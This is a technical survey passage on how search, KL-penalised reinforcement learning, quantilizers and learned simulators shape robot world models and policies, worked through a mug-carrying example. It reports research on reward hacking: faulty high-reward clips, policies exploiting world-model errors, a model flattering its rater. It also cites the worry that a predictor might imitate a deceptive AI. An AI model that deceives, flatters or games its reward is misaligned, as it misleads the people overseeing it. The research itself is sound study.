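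Robot recordings have a similar bias, and it affects interactive world models, which are supposed to predict failures too. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran the altered versions to see which failed. Cosmos Policy's own estimate of success was above one half for 79% of 484 failures from one group of LIBERO tasks, and its estimates distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Further training on altered actions with known results reduced the share of failures rated above one half to 30%, but the retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, compared with 31% for a comparison model.

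In a test with a real arm moving a cup, the video-predicting model Ctrl-World, trained only on successful demonstrations, predicted a success-like picture for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Two repaired versions did so for 10 and 12. This bias toward predicting success isn't universal. On LIBERO's longest tasks, Cosmos Policy predicted failure for nearly every attempt, including the successful ones.

### Unfamiliar goals

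A trained network learns to generate clips like those that accompanied each caption or score, rather than calculating p(v) and p(g | v) and multiplying them. The training loss doesn't force its outputs for different goals to be consistent. For a common goal, the data keep its outputs close to what Bayes' rule would give. But in a set of 1.4 million clips, the size of LVP's, only about 210 would meet the two-second goal, and 140 of those would show the shortcut. The captions probably wouldn't mention the time.

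The network then has to extrapolate from goals that are better covered in its training data. It might show the careful motion at several times its normal speed, which no person has done, or show the mug jumping to the shelf. It might also generate an ordinary careful clip that misses the deadline, which keeps the human habit only because the model failed to follow the instruction.

*MiraBench* (2026) reports that the video model Wan 2.2, given an instruction describing a failed attempt to lift a milk carton, generated a clean, successful lift. If the model had conditioned on that description by Bayes' rule, a successful lift would have had almost no probability. *MiraBench* attributes the result to training data in which most attempts succeed, though the model may also just be poor at reading descriptions of failure.

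A developer also can't rely on the model's uncertainty to detect an unfamiliar goal. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that generative models can be confident far from their training data, which undermines methods that avoid whatever the model is uncertain about.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem by generating clips without the goal and discarding them until one meets it. If the check is accurate, the accepted clip is an exact sample from the model's prior conditioned on the goal. But this takes 1/P(g) clips on average, where P(g) is the probability that a clip generated this way meets the goal. That is about 3 clips for success, 76 for the five-second goal and 6,700 for the two-second goal. At the 11 seconds NEO's generator takes per clip, 6,700 clips would take about 20 hours.

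### What a rare goal implies about the scene

Even a model that follows Bayes' rule may infer an explanation for a rare goal that the operator did not expect. Hubinger and colleagues treat a predictive model as one that infers which hidden circumstances most likely produced an observation. Their paper is mainly about language models, but it includes models that generate video. They suggest that if a video breaks the laws of physics, the model may infer that it comes from an animated film and continue it as one.

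Sped-up clips could have a similar effect. Suppose one training clip in a thousand is a sped-up recording in which the mug always reaches the shelf within two seconds. If we add these clips to the example, they make up 87% of the total under the two-second goal, and the harmful shortcut's share falls to 9%. The generator would show careful human movements at a speed nobody intended a robot to copy.

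The most likely explanation for a feat also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from humans in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. Similarly, as generated clips spread through web video, a model asked for a spectacular feat may produce the kind of footage that other models generate, in which no person performed the feat.

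They worry most about requests for work beyond what people can do. A model asked for a complete solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) might infer that a deceptive AI wrote it, and then predict what such an AI would write. Moving a mug carries no comparable danger, but there too the model's prediction will draw less on human behavior as it becomes less plausible that a person did the task.

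Hubinger and colleagues still consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level work from such models, provided operators ask for things that people could plausibly do. They also suggest adding more observations to rule out unwanted explanations. For a robot, these might be an ordinary camera speed, a person in view and an intact plate at the end.

### Does staying close to the model mean staying close to people?

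Developers who use reinforcement learning can add a KL penalty, as Dreamer 4's did. For a new distribution q, the objective is average reward minus β times KL(q ‖ p), and it can also be written as

E_q[r] − β·KL(q ‖ p) = β ln Z − β·KL(q ‖ p_β).

β ln Z does not depend on q, so q = p_β, the tilted distribution, maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. If real training reached this optimum, a developer could use the prior, the reward and β to work out which human habits would survive.

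Training with a reward doesn't always reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in language-model training. Hubinger and colleagues add that models trained on human feedback often lose variety by settling on one of several equally good answers, which wouldn't happen at the optimum. They leave open whether such models are still conditioned predictors. Even if they are, the reward may not correspond to the intended condition. A model rewarded for scenes that a rater finds beautiful could learn to show beautiful scenes or to flatter the rater.

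*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) raises a more basic objection about the prior itself. It argues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tends to amplify simple behaviours in an imitative model, and these may not be the behaviours of the people it imitates. Its theory uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run. The experiments support parts of the argument, but the paper acknowledges that they do not directly validate the theory.

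The mug example suggests why the objection is plausible. A shortcut with a prior probability of 0.0001 carries a penalty of 9.2 nats, whether one person in 10,000 really takes it or the network assigned that probability by mistake. Hubinger and colleagues explain how such mistakes arise. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but only indirectly for giving some probability to what nobody would do. A large enough reward can therefore turn a small error in the model of people into the robot's usual behaviour.

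*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes an imitator that stays cautious about any action its demonstrators might never take. With this imitator as the prior, a penalty for departing from it could keep even a superhuman planner from taking such actions. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of such an imitator.

Another way to limit the damage is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is conditioning on the goal g of being in the top q, so P(g) = q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the bound as 10 times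 for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. No other strategy with the same guarantee on harm has higher expected usefulness.

If the robot ranks the mug clips by speed, and every hurried success is faster than every careful one, the top 10% is 50% hurried clips, 49.9% careful clips and 0.1% shortcuts. The top 1% is 99% hurried clips and 1% shortcuts, and the top 0.01% is all shortcuts.

MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games, which limits the guarantee for robots. Choosing from the top 10% ten times in a row could make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the video model. The bound also compares the robot with the video model, not with the people in the videos. If the model's generated videos show plates being knocked down ten times as often as people knock them down, a robot choosing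 once from the model's top 10% could do so up to a hundred times as often as people do.

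## What have search and reinforcement learning done to these policies in practice?

Roboticists optimise policies to make robots succeed more often, so the researchers in this section measured success rates, the quality of generated video and the accuracy of predictions. A few also described new movements that appeared during training. None appears to have tested whether a robot behaved less like a person after optimisation. Their methods also show what each system rewards and what, if anything, keeps it close to its original behaviour.

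### Asking for a high score

The mildest method is to train a policy on recordings labelled with their scores and then ask it for a high score, as Decision Transformer did in 2021. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in one framework, which treats target scores and goal states as outcomes that a policy can be conditioned on. It defines the score as the average reward over the rest of the episode, with zero reward for any steps missing because the run ended early.

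*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the ideal policy of this kind as

π(a | x, R) = β(a | x) × f(R | x, a) / f(R | x),

where β(a | x) is the probability of action a in situation x in the recordings, and f is the probability density of the score R. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to one action at a time instead of a whole video.

For a score higher than any in the recordings, both f terms are zero and the formula gives no answer, although a trained network will still output an action. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener and colleagues examine when requesting a score works at all. One condition, which Paster and colleagues proved, is that a high score must not reveal good luck.

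### Rewarding smooth motion

EVA applies reinforcement learning to the video generator itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*) started with LVP, the planner trained on clips of people and robots. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it further on 1,050 robot demonstrations for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, and 250 for a real two-armed robot. This extra training may have overwritten some of what LVP had learned about human motion.

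To score a clip, a frozen inverse dynamics model (IDM) decodes it into joint positions, 16 per second in these two settings. Differences between successive positions give the velocity, differences between velocities give the acceleration, and differences between accelerations give the jerk. The reward is

R = −(0.5·P_jerk + 0.25·P_acceleration + 2·P_speed limit + 1·P_acceleration limit).

The first two penalties are quadratic for small values and linear for large ones. The other two are zero unless the commands exceed limits set for the robot. The reward has no term for the task, the objects or any people in the scene.

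For each prompt, the generator produces eight clips. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each clip's reward, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and makes the better clips more likely. It updates only a small set of added weights, in small clipped steps, and penalizes divergence from the base model with a KL term weighted at 0.004. The simulation run took 136 steps and about six days on eight GPUs.

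| Measure | Before EVA | After EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with plausible robot motion | 70.5% | 91.4% |
| Videos with plausible contact and object motion | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Videos that follow the instruction | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Successful execution, 21 RoboTwin tasks | 45.8% | 52.3% |
| Successful execution, three groups of LIBERO tasks | 46.5% to 63.5% | 53.5% to 70.0% |

People rated 210 anonymised videos from each model for the first three rows. The real robot also succeeded more often on both familiar and new tasks. The gain doesn't depend on the IDM that supplied the reward. When a different, separately trained IDM decoded the same two models' videos, success still rose from 43.5% to 49.7%.

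Wang and colleagues also used the reward to select clips without training on it. On three tasks, executing the best of four clips from the base model raised success from 53.0% to 63.3%, compared with 65.0% after EVA's training. Choosing from four clips shifts the distribution by at most 0.64 nats per plan, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling, so most of the improvement was possible while staying very close to the base model.

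EVA's KL penalty would have allowed the model to shift much further than it did. At a weight of 0.004, a reward one standard deviation above average offsets 250 nats of divergence. The small updates and an early stop probably did more than the penalty to limit the shift.

The team had to stop training early because longer training produced clips with high rewards but obvious faults, such as wrong contacts, distorted robot arms or almost no movement. A robot that stands still incurs little penalty for jerky motion. The team inspected clips from a separate validation set and ended training once these had largely stopped improving. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports that other rewards, many of them taken from general video generation, similarly gave high scores to clips that failed the task.

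EVA's reward probably preserves much of the way people reach for things, because ordinary reaching is smooth, but it discourages fast movement. Making the same movement in half the time doubles the velocity, quadruples the acceleration and multiplies the jerk by eight, so the jerk penalty at each moment can rise 64-fold. That should favour carrying a full mug slowly, but it could also weaken quick movements that people make for good reasons, such as shaking a bottle. Success on the two shaking tasks still rose slightly, from 46 to 47 and from 49 to 50 out of 50, so if training made the shaking gentler, it didn't lower the success rate.

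The reward has no direct effect on a choice between two equally smooth movements. If grasping the handle means turning the wrist more than grasping the rim, training will favour the rim. Gently pushing a plate off the counter is penalised no more than gently moving the mug around it, and may be penalised less if the path is straighter. The policy receives almost no penalty for waiting for a toddler to pass, or for never moving at all.

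### Searching without a model of people

The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) searches for commands that lead to a goal image, and it has no model of what a person would do. An encoder first learned to predict the missing parts of videos as features rather than pixels, using 22 million videos and images that included tutorials and other YouTube footage. The developers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how the features will change after a command. They trained this network on under 62 hours of teleoperated robot video, which had no labels for the task or for success.

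Write z for the features of the current frame, s for the gripper's position, z_g for the features of the goal image and P for the prediction after a sequence of T commands. The planner looks for the commands that minimise

‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

the total absolute difference between the predicted features and the goal's. It uses the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing random command sequences from a normal distribution centred on zero. The network predicts the result of each, and the planner moves the distribution towards the sequences that come closest to the goal. After several rounds it executes the first command and replans.

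The search starts from random movements centred on standing still, so the handle grasp has no advantage over the rim grasp. People in the web video influence only the features, which determine how similar two scenes are rated, while teleoperators influence which movements the second network predicts accurately. As with any goal image, the search scores only the end of each imagined sequence, so it favours keeping the mug upright on the way only if tilting it would change the final picture.

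The latest successor comes from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 robot datasets. These cover 12 kinds of robot and include 6,692 hours with recorded actions. The error of the predictions fell with training compute C along the curve

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where A, α, γ and the irreducible error E are fitted constants. Lower error went with more successful planning, in tests that covered more than 50,000 episodes.

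RoboJEPA's search draws its candidate actions from a uniform distribution, which contains no human preference either. On a real Franka arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting, and picking and placing. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. A person would also keep hold of the object, but the planner does so because the larger model predicts what will happen if it lets go.

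A planner of this kind can fail because feature distance is a poor measure of progress. In simulated goal-image tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1% success for its own system, which represents scenes as objects, and 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. For placing objects, the rates were 76.7% and 0%. The weaker systems' feature distance to the goal image tracked the gripper's distance from its target less closely, even when calculated from real frames instead of predicted ones, so better predictions alone would not have fixed the problem.

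Search can also start from a learned policy. In *τ0-WM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe a system from the robot company AgiBot that samples several chunks of actions from a world action model (WAM). The system first ranks the chunks by how closely they match the actions the model has learned to predict. It simulates the candidates and scores their progress on the task only if the top-ranked chunk looks unreliable. After simulating them, it gives the most promising simulated future back to the model, which generates a revised action.

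The ranking favours behaviour that is typical of the training data. Of τ0-WM's 27,300 training hours, about 17,800 come from teleoperated robots and 6,500 from people using handheld grippers. The other 3,000 hours are first-person video of people, which trained only the video predictions. Typical behaviour therefore means that of robot operators and people using grippers, though ordinary human behaviour contributes indirectly through the predicted video.

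### Rewarding a robot for matching its own video

Researchers have only recently begun to apply reinforcement learning to WAMs. Lu and colleagues describe three settings where robots in general can be trained this way: a physics simulator, which differs from reality; the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences; and a learned world model, which may be wrong. They consider scalable reinforcement learning for WAMs an open problem.

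*WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) rewards the action component of a WAM for reproducing the video that the WAM generates. The action component controls the robot in a physics simulator, and the reward measures how similar the resulting frames are to the generated ones. Meanwhile, the video component trains on the robot's successful attempts.

| System | LIBERO-Object | Watering plants |
|---|---|---|
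| Before reinforcement learning | 68% | 19% |
| Existing method, actions only | 78% | 18% |
| WAM-RL, video and actions | 82% | 22% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that long tasks require improving both components. The evidence is thin, since it is a three-point gain on one long task. When they compared similarity measures on that task, the success rate was 21% with pixels, 19% with optical flow and 16% to 17% with two kinds of learned features. Optical flow separated successes from failures best, but it didn't improve the success rate. They suggest that pixels work better because the video component learned to predict pixels, and because comparing pixels penalizes large departures from the video more heavily.

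This reward trains the robot to follow its generated video more closely. If the video shows the robot taking a mug by the handle, training pushes the arm to do the same, whether or not the handle is the best choice. Training also changes the video. Training on the robot's own successful attempts resembles conditioning on success, and it means human examples make up less and less of what the video component has learned from. After this training, the generated videos more often showed the robot missing a grasp, adjusting its gripper and trying again.

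Without a penalty for change, training the video component left the action component unable to interpret its features. Qian and colleagues therefore penalised the KL divergence between the new features z and the old ones z_old, treating each as the centre of a normal distribution. If the two distributions have the same spread σ, the penalty is

½ Σ (z − z_old)² / σ².

This number, measured in nats, does not limit how much more likely any particular video can become. A small change in the features could move the grasp from the handle to the rim, while a large change might not affect the grasp. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also restricts how much the model can learn.

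*R²-WAM* (2026) uses demonstrations as a minimum standard. It builds on Fast-WAM, which generates no video when deployed, and first improves the video component's predictions of what actions will do. It then trains the policy to avoid actions whose predicted progress is lower than the demonstration's. An action predicted to make more progress than the demonstrator's is not penalized, even if it looks very different.

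### Training inside a learned simulator

Most work with learned simulators trains a separate policy rather than a WAM. *PrimeSim* (2026) starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and runs 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside a world model, with a classifier labeling each imagined attempt as a success or failure. Success on LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2% in the benchmark's own physics simulator, and the world model's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The close match shows that the policy was not just learning to exploit the world model's errors, at least over a deliberately short training run.

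In *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, Han and Yilmaz (2026) use "WAM" for a world model that also learns to infer actions. They trained a policy by behaviour cloning on eight simulated tasks, then refined it with reinforcement learning inside the frozen WAM. Average success rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. To improve this much, the refined policy must often have acted differently from the cloned one, but success rates don't show how its actions changed.

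In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of new behaviour. They trained a world model on 30 hours of mostly unsupervised robot play with objects, on tasks generated by a vision-language model. They then cloned a diffusion policy from at most ten demonstrations and improved it inside the world model, using a reward for predicted task progress.

The method changes only the random noise w from which the policy generates an action, a = g(x, w), where x is the robot's situation. The network g stays frozen. Instead of drawing w from a standard normal distribution, a small second network learns which noise leads to a high reward. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so

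KL[new actions ‖ old actions] ≤ KL[new noise ‖ standard noise].

For instance, moving the mean of one noise value by two standard deviations can shift the action distribution by at most 2 nats of KL divergence. Yin and colleagues don't use this bound, but it explains why freezing the network restrains the policy without a separate penalty.

Success on the real robot improved by up to 65%. The robot also learned to recover from mistakes in ways that its demonstrations didn't show, such as scooping up an object. Since the network was frozen, the original policy could already have produced each of these actions, and training made them more likely. Scooping is harmless and a person might well do it, but a policy kept close to the one cloned from demonstrations can still act in ways that none of its demonstrators did.

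### Exploiting errors

A policy exploits a world model when it finds actions whose results the model predicts wrongly and uses them to earn rewards it would not earn in reality. *RENEW* (2026) calls this the central vulnerability of learning inside a model.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box in the world model jump into the hand. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the world model.

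Yin and colleagues saw exploitation mainly in world models that were trained on human demonstrations and were biased towards predicting success. Training in one such model was unstable and lowered the real success rate. In several other runs, policies that took nonsensical actions in the model still did well on the real robot, perhaps because the robot never met the situations that triggered those actions. Long training could still reduce real success while results in the model improved, so Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop early, or penalising departure from the original policy.

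*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. Under a weaker definition, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which exploitation can be avoided.

An exploitable model can remove a human habit that works. Suppose a cloned policy takes the mug by the handle 80% of the time. In reality the handle grasp succeeds 80% of the time and the rim grasp 50%, but the world model puts them at 65% and 70%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β then has these optimal results:

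| Training | Handle grasps | Success in the model | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 71% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| β = 0.01 | 3% | 69.9% | 50.8% |

A stronger penalty, like the one that kept Dreamer 4 close to its behavior-cloned policy, limits the damage. It also keeps the policy's actions similar to those in its demonstrations, where training data is most plentiful for a model trained on similar recordings.

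The other remedy is to keep correcting the world model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) does this by adding the policy's own attempts to the model's training data after each round of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. In the mug example, a corrected model would bring back the handle grasp because it works better, but not a habit that only slows the robot down, such as stepping aside for someone carrying something hot, unless the reward also counted that habit.
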